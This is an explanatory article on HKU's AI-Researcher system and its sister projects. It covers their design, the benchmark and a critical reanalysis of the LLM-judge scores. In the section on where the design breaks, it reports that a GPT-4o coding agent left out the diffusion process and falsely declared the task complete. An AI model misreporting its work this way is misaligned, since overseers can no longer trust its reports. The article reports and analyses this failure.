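# AI-Researcher: the University of Hong Kong's open-source autonomous research agent

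## What is AI-Researcher, and how is it related to AutoAgent and DeepCode?

AI-Researcher is a publicly available program that automates machine-learning research. A user supplies a list of published papers. The program analyzes them, selects an idea for a new method, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a manuscript formatted like a conference paper. Jiabin Tang, Lianghao Xia, Zhonghang Li and Chao Huang built it in Huang's Data Intelligence Lab at the University of Hong Kong (HKU).

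According to *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the system needs 10 to 15 reference papers as input, and users who already have an idea can supply that too. It produces code and a report on the background, method, experiments and results. The lab tested it on diffusion models (which generate images and other data), vector quantization (which compresses data into a fixed set of codes), graph neural networks and recommender systems. A computer can do all of this work with public datasets and graphics processors, so the paper's "scientific discovery" means, in practice, new machine-learning methods.

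The code came out before the paper. A draft README for *AI-Researcher* (2025) has a release note dated 2 March 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *AI-Researcher* entry, in a catalogue of open-source projects, gives 11 March as the day the repository appeared on GitHub. The paper followed on 24 May, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for its 2025 meeting. Work on the public code seems to have slowed since. SourcePulse's *AI-Researcher by HKUDS* (HKUDS is the lab's GitHub account), an undated listing that gives the repository's age as one year, dates the last change to six months earlier. The same listing notes that the README states no licence, so anyone can download the code but the terms for reusing it are unclear.

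Two other projects use the name AI-Researcher. One is a 2024 system by Si and colleagues that proposes research ideas. *Nova* (2024), a paper on generating such ideas, discusses it. The other is from an unrelated group at Westlake University in Hangzhou, which has a website under the name at a .net address.

### Agents, backbone models and multi-agent systems

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a script, receives the result, and chooses again. *AutoAgent* (Tang, Fan and Huang, 2025) describes this loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The process consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, and the environments in which the agent can act. The state is the agent's context,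 which is the running record of its actions and their results. If a script crashes, the error message enters the context, and the next action may be an edit to the faulty line.

AI-Researcher does not include the backbone model that makes these choices. Users enter access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another provider, and the program sends its requests there. The repository's example commands name two versions of Claude 3.5 from October 2024.

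In a multi-agent system, several agents share the work, each with its own instructions and tools. AutoAgent defines agent number i as a function πᵢ: Sᵢ → Aᵢ, from its states to its actions, and gives every agent one special action that hands the task to another agent. Often an orchestrator splits up a job, passes the pieces to workers and collects what they return. This arrangement is flexible, but it is also more expensive and complex, and errors compound from one agent to the next. Where the steps are known in advance, a fixed workflow can be more stable. AI-Researcher is a multi-agent system whose main stages follow a set order, from literature and ideas to code and experiments, and then to writing.

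### What AI-Researcher claimed to add

An earlier system, the AI Scientist, already covered this whole process. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced it in 2024. It generates a project idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and evaluates its own work. One mode starts from code templates that people have written for a topic, and another explores without them. UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (March 2026) announced a Nature paper on the system by researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI, the Vector Institute and Oxford.

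In the introduction to the AI-Researcher paper, Tang and colleagues criticise specialised tools that handle only literature analysis or experiment design. They later acknowledge that recent work had already combined ideas, experiments and writing in one system, and they describe theirs as building on it. They claim three improvements: agents that match each mathematical formula with working code, a cycle of coding and criticism modelled on a student and an adviser, and a staged writing process that keeps a long manuscript consistent. They also provide Scientist-Bench, a benchmark for comparing the system's papers with 22 published ones.

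Each improvement addresses a familiar weakness of language models, but the quality of a generated paper also depends on things other than the agent's design. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that newer backbone models produced much better papers in that system, and that more computing power for the experimental search also helped. A fair comparison of two research agents would have to give them the same backbone model and the same computing power.

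### AutoAgent and Auto-Deep-Research

The lab released three related projects within a few months of AI-Researcher. They differ most plainly in what goes in and what comes out.

| Project | Public from | Input | Output | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAgent | February 2025 | A plain-language request | An agent, tool or workflow, or the answer to a task | GAIA |
| Auto-Deep-Research | Early 2025 | A question or task, with files if needed | An answer or report | GAIA |
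| AI-Researcher | March 2025 | Reference papers, with or without an idea | Code and a new paper | Scientist-Bench |
| DeepCode | May 2025 | An existing paper or a written specification | A code repository | PaperBench Code-Dev |

AutoAgent is a general tool that lets people who cannot program create agents by describing them in ordinary language. One agent compares the request with the tools and agents already available and lists what is missing in a structured form. Another writes the missing tools, tests them and repairs them if they fail. A third assembles the new agents and adds an orchestrator if there are several.

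In one demonstration, the lab asked AutoAgent for a "Financial Agent" that could manage private documents and look up company accounts online. AutoAgent split the job between two agents, a document manager and a market researcher, wrote tools for fetching balance sheets and cash-flow statements, and added an orchestrator to coordinate the agents. The first attempt hit a syntax error, which AutoAgent corrected by itself. In another demonstration, it built a workflow in which three models solve the same mathematics problem and vote on the answer. Voting scored 75.6% on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 74.2% for the best single model.

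The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that test general AI assistants on reasoning, web browsing and handling different file types. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoAgent answered 55.15% of the 165 validation questions correctly. It ranked second in the paper's comparison, behind the closed-source agent h2oGPTe, which got 63.64%.

Tang and colleagues write that AutoAgent "significantly outperforms all open-source agent systems" on GAIA, but their table shows it answering 91 of 165 questions correctly, only one more than the next open-source entry, Langfun Agent (54.55%). AutoAgent was clearly ahead on the easiest level (71.70% to 60.38%) and behind on the middle one (53.49% to 59.30%), and both scored 26.92% on the hardest. The rival figures come from a public leaderboard, to which teams submitted systems with different backbone models, so the ranking compares whole products rather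 than designs.

Auto-Deep-Research is an assistant that runs on AutoAgent (HKU Institute of Data Science, 2025). HKU (2025) announced it on 4 March as a tool for web research, programming, document analysis and report writing. HKU Institute of Data Science (2025) calls its performance comparable to that of OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web and writes reports. AutoAgent's GAIA table doesn't include Deep Research, so it can't be used to check that claim. Auto-Deep-Research has a narrower task than AI-Researcher, since it gathers and analyses material for a user, whereas AI-Researcher is supposed to propose a new method and test it experimentally.

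### DeepCode

DeepCode takes a finished research paper and tries to rebuild the code behind it. It can also produce websites and server software from a written description. A directory entry dates DeepCode's release to 14 May 2025, ten days before the AI-Researcher paper, and the DeepCode paper came out in December.

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once. A long paper and a growing body of code soon crowd out the details that matter. The system works in three phases.

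It first divides the paper by its headings so that agents can fetch one part at a time. One agent maps the overall method and the experiments. Another extracts the pseudocode, equations, network layers and training settings. A planning agent merges their findings into a blueprint that lists the files to write, the order to write them in, the software they need and the results that would count as a successful reproduction.

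The second phase writes the files one by one. After each file the system clears the model's context and stores a short summary of what the file does, what other files can call in it and what it depends on. For file number t, the model receives

Xₜ = (B, the relevant part of Mₜ₋₁),

where B is the blueprint and Mₜ₋₁ the collection of summaries so far. The input therefore stays compact as the repository grows. When the blueprint is thin on detail, the system can also look up similar code in existing repositories. The last phase checks for missing or empty files, runs the program in an isolated environment and feeds the error messages back for repair until the code runs or the attempts run out.

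The test was PaperBench Code-Dev, an OpenAI benchmark that involves writing code to implement 20 papers from the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference without using the original authors' repositories. A grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini model compared the submitted code with a detailed checklist, and the score is the weighted share of items that passed. The grader read the code without running it, so a high score means that the right components appear to be present, but doesn't show that the program reproduced the paper's results.

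Li and colleagues compared DeepCode with four groups, on three different selections of papers:

| Comparison group | Papers | DeepCode | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agents on models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 73.5% | 43.3% |
| PaperCoder, a specialised paper-to-code system | 20 | 73.5% | 51.1% |
| Commercial coding agents | 5 | 84.8% | 58.7% (Claude Code) |
| Machine-learning PhD students and graduates | 3 | 75.9% | 72.4% |

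The commercial comparison is the most informative about DeepCode's design because DeepCode, Claude Code and Cursor (58.4%) all used the same backbone model. OpenAI's Codex (40.0%) used a different one. DeepCode's 26-point lead over Claude Code and Cursor is good evidence that the blueprint and the summaries help, though the comparison covered only five papers. The general agents' scores came from the original PaperBench study and from older models, so part of DeepCode's lead over them may reflect progress in the models.

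The comparison with humans rests on less evidence. It sets the average of DeepCode's runs against the best of three human attempts, which favours the humans, but it covers only three papers. DeepCode's 3.5-point lead is also smaller than the ±4.5 margin the researchers report for its average. The result is therefore safer to read as a tie, although HKUDS claims in the DeepCode repository's README that the system "surpasses human experts".

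None of these percentages can be compared with AI-Researcher's results. DeepCode works from a paper that specifies the method, and a checklist records what the code should contain. When AI-Researcher has to find its own idea, it has no such specification, so a judge must decide whether the idea was worth pursuing as well as whether the code implements it.

### Do the projects share code?

The clearest connection is between AutoAgent and Auto-Deep-Research, because the university says one is based on the other. The evidence linking AI-Researcher to AutoAgent is indirect. The draft README in AI-Researcher's repository first describes AI-Researcher, then gives AutoAgent's installation steps, commands and GAIA instructions under the heading "How to Use AutoAgent". The two projects' setup files also ask for keys to the same seven model providers, in the same order, and Jiabin Tang is first author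 of both the AI-Researcher and AutoAgent papers.

This evidence makes it likely that AI-Researcher grew out of the AutoAgent work. It does not prove that the finished system runs on AutoAgent's code, because a lab can reuse an old manual as a template for documenting new software.

The visible link between AI-Researcher and DeepCode is that Zhonghang Li and Chao Huang co-wrote both systems' papers. Both systems also search existing repositories for code that matches the method they have to implement, but there is no good evidence that DeepCode reuses AI-Researcher's code. DeepCode is not simply a replacement for AI-Researcher either. HKUDS gave DeepCode a new web interface in February 2026, but it still starts from a paper or description that somebody else has written.

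### Novix

Several third-party sites present a web service called Novix as the hosted version of AI-Researcher. AI Agent Automation's *HKUDS/AI-Researcher* entry, updated in April 2026, calls Novix the "production version". Unikorn's Vietnamese-language *Novix* listing describes the product by describing the HKU system, and labels it an "AI agentic co-scientist". Koya University's *Artificial intelligence in scientific research* recommends the Novix site to researchers for finding information, organising sources and developing research questions and plans.

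The service's own promotion is more modest. *Novix AI Introduction*, posted in July 2026 by an account named novix .science, advertises help with finding, summarising and organising papers. It does not offer to run experiments or write a complete paper, and it mentions neither HKU nor AI-Researcher. Novix may well come from the same team, but the lab's published results for AI-Researcher do not show how well the commercial service works.

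## How does it turn a list of papers into a manuscript?

Tang and colleagues illustrate their system with a run on one benchmark task, rotation_vq. The "vq" stands for vector quantization, which replaces each vector (a list of numbers that represents, for example, part of an image) with the closest match in a limited table called a codebook. The target paper is probably *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a method that fits the task's name and subject.

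The method deals with a training problem. A neural network learns from gradients, which show how a small change in each number would affect the error. Choosing the closest codebook entry is an abrupt jump, so no gradient can pass through it. The usual workaround copies the gradient from the codebook entry q to the original vector e unchanged. All the vectors that share a codebook entry then get the same correction, however far they are from it. Fifty and colleagues instead express the replacement as a rotation and a rescaling:

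q̃ = (‖q‖ / ‖e‖) R e

R is the rotation that aligns e with q, and the fraction scales the result to the length of q. The output is the same as before, but the gradient that reaches e now depends on where e lies relative to q. R and the fraction both depend on e, but the program has to treat them as constants during training, which the formula doesn't show. AI-Researcher has to carry details like this from a paper into working code.

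### What the user supplies

The user supplies 10 to 15 papers, a choice of datasets and, optionally, an idea. The benchmark has two levels of task, both of which give the system references and datasets. Level-1 tasks also include a written research instruction, while Level-2 tasks leave the system to work out what to try.

Every paper in the benchmark has a Level-1 task, but only one of the six vector quantization papers also has a Level-2 task. The rotation_vq run was probably Level-1, then.

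The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how much a Level-1 instruction reveals. In the main description, Tang and colleagues write that they leave out technical specifications and architectural details. But the prompt in their appendix tells a language model to describe the target paper's components, key parameters and step-by-step workings in enough detail for a researcher to reproduce the core method. The prompt excludes only the experimental results, the background and the names of the model and its special modules. If the lab used the prompt as printed, a Level-1 run is closer to rebuilding a known method than to inventing one, and the instruction for rotation_vq would have described the rotation itself.

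### Reading the papers and their code

The agents do all their work inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment that protects the rest of the user's computer from faulty commands. The container comes with standard machine-learning software such as PyTorch, and the agents can install more packages as needed.

The Knowledge Acquisition Agent acts first. It receives the list of papers with the results of a GitHub search for them, and picks at least five code repositories as references. Its prompt tells it to prefer repositories that

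- have more stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like
- are recent
- have a detailed README file
- have a clear structure and well-commented code
- use Python and, for deep learning, PyTorch.

The repositories must also be relevant to the research idea, and the paper's main text lists a further criterion, the influence of the associated research, measured by citations. These criteria favour popular, readable code but do not include whether the code reproduces the results of the paper it accompanies, so an error in a popular repository could pass into the new project.

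For each chosen repository, the agent downloads the matching paper's LaTeX source from the preprint server arXiv. LaTeX is a typesetting format in which formulas appear as text.

Next, the Resource Analyst breaks the research idea into what Tang and colleagues call atomic concepts, which are small enough to investigate one at a time. Two sub-agents then work on each concept. The Paper Analyst searches the LaTeX files for the formal definition and the mathematics, and can query a document directly, for example to get the formula for a particular network. The Code Analyst uses these notes to list the files in the repositories, find the ones that implement the formula and record the relevant functions. The combined notes form a profile of the concept, and the process repeats until every concept has one.

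In the rotation example, the codebook lookup might be one concept and the rotation another. The Paper Analyst would extract a formula like the one above. If one of the repositories implemented the rotation, the Code Analyst could find the lines that compute it, including the command that makes PyTorch treat R as a constant.

Tang and colleagues expect pairing formulas with code to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This is plausible because the agent that writes the program can consult a real implementation instead of relying on the model's memory. But they didn't test the system without the pairing to measure how much it helps.

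### Choosing an idea

If the user doesn't supply an idea, the Idea Generator looks for gaps and contradictory findings in the collected papers and code, then proposes five distinct research directions. Each proposal covers the problem, the weaknesses of existing methods, the motivation, the new method, its technical details and the expected outcome. The system ranks the five on scientific novelty, technical soundness and "transformative potential", and develops the top-ranked one into a full proposal. Tang and colleagues credit this approach to a 2024 study of idea generation by Si and colleagues.

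The system ranks the ideas before running any experiments, so the ranking is a forecast of which idea will work. It's hard to judge how good that forecast is because the appendix includes the prompts of the other main agents but not the Idea Generator's. The paper also doesn't describe a search for earlier work that already contains the winning idea, which would be needed to claim that the idea is new.

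The paper also puts the steps in a puzzling order. The Idea Generator comes after the Resource Analyst, but the Resource Analyst starts by breaking down an idea, and a Level-2 run doesn't have one yet. The system may go through the material twice, first to find an idea and then to work out how to implement it.

### Planning, coding and review

The Plan Agent turns the notes into instructions for building the project. Its plan has four parts:

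- **Data:** which datasets to use, where they are, and how to load and prepare them.
- **Model:** the formulas, with the reference papers and code for each.
- **Training:** the loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce), the optimisation method, the settings and what to log.
- **Testing:** the metrics, the test data and the criteria for success.

The Code Agent then writes the program. It can study the reference repositories but can't import code from them directly. It has to rewrite what it needs, note where the code came from and keep everything in one self-contained project. Its prompt also tells it to implement every component of the plan, use the exact datasets it names and take no shortcuts without approval.

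The first version is a prototype. The Code Agent usually trains it for only one or two epochs (passes through the training data) or on a small part of the dataset. This is enough to show whether the program runs, before the system uses computing time on a full experiment.

The Advisor Agent, which is really a group of agents, reviews the prototype. A Judge Agent goes through the atomic concepts one by one, and a Code Review Agent reads the project to check that it implements each of them and is not a "toy implementation". The Code Review Agent can open files but not run them, so this review can catch a missing component more easily than a fault that appears only when the program runs. The Code Agent then revises the program, and the cycle can repeat several times.

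If a prototype works and addresses the review, it moves on to a full experiment. If it keeps failing, the system labels the implementation "unfeasible". The paper doesn't describe the system then returning to the four ideas it had ranked lower. Tang and colleagues list as future work the ability to change an idea when it runs into obstacles.

Once there are results, an Experiment Analysis Agent examines the numbers, plots and generated images. It suggests changes to the code and further experiments, including any reported in the reference papers. Its prompt includes an instruction to suggest experiments that "prove the effectiveness and superiority of the idea". This is poor guidance for a scientific adviser because it assumes the idea works. Experiments to find where the method fails would be at least as useful.

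In the rotation_vq run, Claude models wrote the code, with separate modules for the model, training and evaluation, and ran the experiments. The finished paper included a performance comparison, ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), plots of the training process and an analysis of the model's internal representations of the data.

The system's prompts call for thorough experiments. The Plan Agent must specify tests and metrics, and the Experiment Analysis Agent must propose visualisations and the kinds of experiment found in related papers. The agents did choose the details, but Tang and colleagues' claim that this range of experiments emerged without explicit instructions is hard to accept. Their discussion of the case study concentrates on the organisation of the code and the variety of the experiments, and doesn't examine whether the new method performed well or whether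 the manuscript reported its results correctly.

### Writing the paper

The Documentation Agent receives the other agents' notes, the code, the logs and the results. In the rotation_vq run, it used GPT-4o. The agent writes the paper in three stages.

1. **Outline.** The agent drafts the headings of a section. Under each heading it leaves comments that explain the purpose of that part, its inputs and outputs, and its connection to the rest.
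2. **Elaboration.** It writes one subsection at a time from the outline and the technical material. It also has a template drawn from papers in the same field, with patterns such as how to introduce a component or explain an equation. The prompt tells it not to copy the template's sentences.
3. **Checklist.** It revises the section against a list of requirements for academic writing.

Tang and colleagues describe the last stage as a check that finds and corrects inaccuracies and omissions. The example they print, for the methodology section, is mostly a check of style. It calls for formal language, consistent notation and more specific headings, such as "Context-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding" instead of "Embedding Layer". It also calls for equations for all the important modules, even where the text already describes them well in words.

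That prompt includes an instruction to verify the equations, but it supplies only the section's current text. The agent could notice that a symbol changes meaning halfway through, but without code or experiment logs it could not detect that the program computes something different from the equation. The checklist also says that if the agent knows no real paper to cite, it may describe the kind of reference it has in mind. This is safer than inventing a citation, but a human then has to supply the missing one.

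### Where the design breaks

The clearest failure that Tang and colleagues report came from the coding stage. The task was to build a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that combines a Vision Transformer with a diffusion process. A Vision Transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a series of patches. In a diffusion process, a model learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. With GPT-4o as the backbone model, the Code Agent built the Vision Transformer, left out the diffusion process and reported that it had finished.

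The lab reworded the prompts and asked for clarification, but the omission persisted. GPT-4o wrote suitable code for a diffusion model when asked for one in a single, separate request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same agent prompts, built both parts and connected them.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o had the knowledge but failed to apply it over a long series of steps, and they suggest that its training had not prepared it for such work. GPT-4o could write diffusion code when asked for it separately, but that task was easier because it did not require combining the diffusion process with a transformer. The length of the interaction and the difficulty of joining the two parts could each explain the failure. To distinguish between these explanations, the lab would have had to ask for the complete Diffusion Transformer in one request.

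Whatever the cause, the episode shows a weakness in how a run ends. The Code Agent declares its own success or failure by calling the function case_resolved or case_not_resolved. An unfinished project can therefore pass as finished unless a reviewer catches the mistake, and this affects the completeness score in the lab's tests. The agent's prompt already requires every component and forbids unapproved shortcuts, so stricter wording is unlikely to be enough. Tang and colleagues recommend mechanisms that check a solution before the agent can stop.

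A second problem is that AI-Researcher has no separate memory system, so its agents rely on the backbone model's limited context throughout the run. Later agents depend heavily on summaries of what earlier ones did, and each summary drops some detail. By the time the system is running experiments or writing the paper, it may have lost a parameter or a finding from the literature that it still needs, and the agent has to reconstruct it or continue without it.

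Suppose a summary of the rotation trick kept the instruction to rotate e towards q but dropped the condition that R must stay constant during training. A program written from that summary could run without an error and still train the network differently from the paper's method. The original files remain in the container, so an agent could look up the condition, but only if something prompted it to check.

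Tang and colleagues propose a searchable store that keeps important details available at every stage. The lab's DeepCode partly does this for code by saving a summary of each file.

The weakest papers also used methods that were too simple, a problem that better memory would not solve. In one Level-1 task on recommender systems, both the human researchers and AI-Researcher gave weights to facts in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about users and products. Only the human researchers then added controlled randomness to the weights to make their selection of facts more robust. They also analysed the theoretical properties of what their model learned, while the generated paper's analysis was little more than an estimate of the computation required. Tang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the backbone models' limited expertise and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. They suggest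 training models on research papers from the relevant field and adding more specialised reasoning and checking steps to the agents.

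## How did the lab test it, and what do the numbers show?

Tang and colleagues tested AI-Researcher on the 22 papers of Scientist-Bench. Agents graded the code it wrote, and five language models compared each generated paper with the human-written target paper. The scores include no human ratings. The models used date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results reflect what the system could do then.

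### How the benchmark works

The lab began with papers from 2022 to 2024. It had a language model generate keywords for 16 research areas, collected the ten most-cited papers for each keyword, and used citation counts to help cut the list to 22. Four are about diffusion models, six about vector quantization, seven about graph neural networks (which learn from networks of connected items), and five about recommender systems. Tang and colleagues write that the benchmark contains only top-tier publications, but their table lists two of the 22 as rejected.

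All 22 papers have a Level-1 task, with the research idea supplied, and six also have a Level-2 task, without it. Three of those six are about recommender systems, and the other fields have one each. The paper's text mentions five Level-2 papers, but the percentages in the results only fit six, so the "five" is probably left over from an earlier version. In Tang and colleagues' preprint, the percentages in the text fit 19 papers and five Level-2 tasks, while the tables cover 22 and six.

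The reading list for each task comes from the target paper's references. A language model scores them on how often the paper cites them (30% of the score), where it cites them (25%), how deeply it discusses them (25%) and how directly they influenced the work (20%). AI-Researcher gets the top 15 to 20. This makes even a Level-2 task easier than open-ended research, because the list is drawn from a finished project, and people starting a new one don't know which papers will turn out to matter.

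The target papers may also have been in the backbone models' training data, which could let the models reproduce a method from memory. The lab describes four kinds of anonymisation to prevent this: masking method names, removing technical details, standardising datasets, and stripping dates and institutions from citations. However, the prompts it published for this cover only the names. One finds the name of the target's model, and another replaces it with "the proposed model" and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A model that had learned the rotation trick in training could still recognise it from a description of its steps.

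### Did the code work?

Completeness, the share of tasks in which the system finishes with code that runs, was 93.8% with Claude models. The failures came from errors such as mismatched array sizes or data types, which the system couldn't fix after several attempts. No whole number of successes out of 22 or 28 tasks gives 93.8%, so the lab must have repeated some tasks, left some out or averaged the results in some other way.

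Completeness relies on the Code Agent's own report of success. The lab's second measure, correctness, is meant to catch faults in code that runs. An Advisor Agent reports on possible faults, and a Judge Agent then grades the code from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.65, below the scale's midpoint of 3, though Tang and colleagues describe it as above the "median threshold" and as a sign that the system met most of the requirements. Vector quantization scored highest, at 3.22, and recommender systems scored lowest, at 2.20.

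The Judge Agent's printed prompt doesn't define the grades, so it's hard to say how faulty a program with a grade of 2.65 is. The grading is also not very independent, because agents with the same names and roles as the graders review the code during a normal run.

The choice of backbone model made a large difference. On a subset of the tasks, the lab got these results:

| Backbone models | Completeness | Correctness |
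|---|---|---|
| Claude series | 87.5% | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o series | 50% | 1.0 |

The GPT-4o programs averaged 1.0, the lowest possible grade, so practically every one received a 1. Many had mismatched arrays or training runs that produced invalid numbers. Others left out essential parts. The Diffusion Transformer, for example, had no diffusion process.

The lab also compared the two task levels on a subset of tasks, using Claude models. The system completed every Level-2 task, but average correctness fell from 2.5 at Level 1 to 2.25 at Level 2. Tang and colleagues explain that some of the system's own ideas were too ambitious for it to implement properly.

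### How the judges rated the papers

To compare the papers, the lab used LLM judges, which are language models that stand in for human reviewers. Tang and colleagues write the procedure as

r, J = PaperReview(RandomSwap(p, y); g)

Here p is the generated paper, y is the target paper, and g is a set of reviewing guidelines based on those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The judge returns a rating r and a written justification J. The rating is a whole number from -3 to 3. A negative rating means the judge prefers the human paper, and 0 means it rates the two as equally good. RandomSwap shuffles the order of the papers, in case a judge favours whichever comes first.

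Five judges rated each generated paper 16 times, which makes 80 ratings per paper. The lab labels a paper "comparable" according to a judge if that judge's average rating for it is at least -1.0. These are the results for the 22 Level-1 tasks:

| Judge | Average rating | Comparable papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.53 | 18 (81.82%) |
| o1-mini | -1.09 | 12 (54.55%) |
| o3-mini | -1.51 | 3 (13.64%) |
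| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | -1.58 | 3 (13.64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -1.70 | 5 (22.73%) |

All five averages are negative, so every judge preferred the human papers overall. Yet Tang and colleagues conclude from the same data that the system's research "approaches the quality of top-tier human research". The threshold for "comparable" makes this conclusion possible, because a paper that a judge rated -1 all 16 times would lose every comparison and still meet it.

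The share of Level-2 scores that pass depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Three of the four fields have only one Level-2 paper each, so their field averages in the lab's table are also the averages for individual papers. Of the 15 averages that five judges gave these three papers, ten are at least -1.0, including two that are exactly -1.0. Only one is at least 0, GPT-4o's 0.12 for the paper on graph neural networks.

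The judges also disagreed about which papers were good. GPT-4o and o1-mini rated all five Level-1 papers on recommender systems comparable, while o3-mini rated none of them comparable. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge could bias the results, and they attribute most of the differences between fields to the judges' preferences. The judges disagreed too much to establish whether quality was consistent across fields, so the paper's conclusion that the system performs consistently doesn't follow.

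Averaging 16 ratings from one judge model reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that all 16 share. The 80 ratings from five models are therefore much weaker evidence than 80 independent reviews would be.

The lab didn't run any other research agent on the benchmark, so the scores don't show whether AI-Researcher's design works better than the AI Scientist's, or better than a single agent with the same backbone model.

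### How would a rejected human paper score?

Tang and colleagues checked the judges against real decisions by ICLR reviewers. They assembled 32 pairs of submissions from 2021 to 2023, each with one accepted and one rejected paper, and favoured pairs with similar content. The judges compared the papers as they did in the main test. They rated the accepted paper higher in 65.62% to 90.62% of pairs and favoured it by an average of 0.31 to 0.99 points.

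The judges got between 3 and 11 of the 32 pairs wrong, although in one appendix the lab describes their agreement with ICLR's decisions as perfect. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the weakest judge, and the lab then dropped it from the main test. The lab's table has no results for o1-mini, one of the five judges in the main test.

By the same figures, the average rejected paper would also count as "comparable". Accepted papers lead by 0.31 to 0.99 points, depending on the judge, so the average rejected paper scores between -0.31 and -0.99 against its accepted counterpart, which is above the -1.0 threshold for every judge.

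For the four judges that took part in both tests, the generated papers can be set beside the rejected ones:

| Judge | Chose the accepted paper | Average rejected ICLR paper | Average generated paper, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.25% | -0.31 | -0.53 |
| o3-mini | 90.62% | -0.70 | -1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.62% | -0.99 | -1.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.25% | -0.69 | -1.70 |

All four judges rated the generated papers further below their targets than they rated rejected ICLR submissions below accepted ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the generated papers, because the lab chose the targets for their citations, and a highly cited paper is probably harder to match than an ordinary accepted one. Still, it gives no reason to think that the typical Level-1 paper was better than a rejected ICLR submission.

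GPT-4o's ratings seem generous, perhaps because it wrote the manuscripts in the lab's standard configuration and may be biased toward its own style. But the table also shows only a small difference between its ratings of accepted and rejected human papers. GPT-4o may simply rate any paper close to 0, which would make it easy for a paper to stay above -1.0.

The validation used only 32 pairs, so a score of 81% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 65% to 91%. Sakana AI, by contrast, compared its own system's automated reviewer with thousands of human decisions. The ICLR decisions were also public years before the lab's test, so the judges may have learned something about these papers in training.

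A more basic limit is that the validation contains no papers known to be machine-written. A judge could rank human papers well and still overrate a fluent manuscript about a poor experiment. In the preprint, Tang and colleagues admit that LLM reviewers often give too much weight to presentation and too little to the originality of the method. This bias is a serious problem for testing a system whose final writing stage works mainly on style.

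In another experiment, the lab had AI-Researcher write papers on seven research problems, using GPT-4o in one version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other. The Claude papers scored slightly higher, by 0.03 points with o1-mini as the judge and by 0.25 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. In the test of the code, by contrast, Claude models had scored 2.75 and GPT-4o models 1.0. The two experiments used different scales and may have used different tasks. Even so, it again looks as if programs of very different quality led to papers that the judges found almost equally good.

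### Does the system do better without instructions?

All five judges rated the papers from Level-2 tasks higher than those from Level-1 tasks, a result Tang and colleagues present as a surprise. The lab suggests that detailed instructions may limit the system's creativity, and that the system does better when it can choose directions that suit its abilities.

Some of the improvement could, however, come from the different mix of fields in the two sets of tasks. Recommender systems make up half of the Level-2 tasks but less than a quarter of the Level-1 tasks, and four of the five judges rated this field highest on Level-1 tasks.

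A simple way to check is to give the Level-1 results the same mix as Level 2. This calculation is not in the lab's paper, but the published field averages are enough to do it. Each of the other three fields counts once and recommender systems count three times. For o1-mini, with the fields in the order diffusion, vector quantization, graph neural networks and recommender systems, this gives

(-1.36 - 0.95 - 1.52 - 3 × 0.42) / 6 = -0.85

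| Judge | Level 1, published | Level 1, reweighted | Level 2, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.53 | -0.45 | -0.23 |
| o1-mini | -1.09 | -0.85 | -0.85 |
| o3-mini | -1.51 | -1.49 | -1.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | -1.58 | -1.34 | -0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -1.70 | -1.31 | -0.95 |

The mix of fields explains only part of the lab's result. With the same mix of fields, o1-mini's improvement disappears, Claude 3.7's falls by about half, and Claude 3.5's shrinks but remains large. The other two change less.

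Two of the published averages are slightly off. Claude 3.7's Level-1 field scores average out to about -1.61, not the published -1.70, so its improvement from Level 1 to Level 2 was smaller than reported, even before the reweighting. GPT-4o's Level-2 field scores average out to about -0.09, not -0.23, which would make its improvement larger.

The remaining difference is based on six papers and varies by field. All five judges gave Level 2 a better average only in vector quantization, which has just one Level-2 paper. In diffusion models, three of the five gave Level 2 a worse average. Tang and colleagues suggest that less compute-intensive fields, particularly recommender systems, benefited more from open-ended work, but o1-mini and Claude 3.7 both rated the recommender papers lower at Level 2 than at Level 1.

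The type of comparison may also matter. A judge can easily see what a Level-1 paper is missing because it develops the same idea as the human paper. Gaps are harder to spot in a Level-2 paper, which may have a different idea. The drop in code correctness at Level 2 counts against the theory that the system picked ideas it could carry out better.

All six Level-2 papers also have Level-1 tasks, so the lab could have used its existing data to compare the two scores for each paper. That would have been a much better comparison because it would have removed the difference in fields and targets, although six pairs would still be too few for a firm conclusion.

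### What was wrong with the weakest papers?

The preprint analyzes the lowest-rated papers from both levels, and this analysis is more critical than the lab's summary of the scores. Tang and colleagues found that the knowledge-graph paper's weaknesses, simple methods and shallow theory, were common. They suspect this is because advanced techniques appear too rarely in the models' training data. The experiments were also often generic and incomplete.

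AI-Researcher tended to insert standard components where human researchers had derived mathematics to fit the particular problem. Examples include ready-made graph networks and InfoNCE, a common formula for training a model to tell related items from unrelated ones.

One of the generated example papers presents a line of PyTorch code as a numbered equation. It labels another equation "Mutual Information", which measures how much one variable reveals about another. But the formula contains only one variable, and it subtracts the average from each value and rescales the result.

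## What did outside researchers find, and how was it received?

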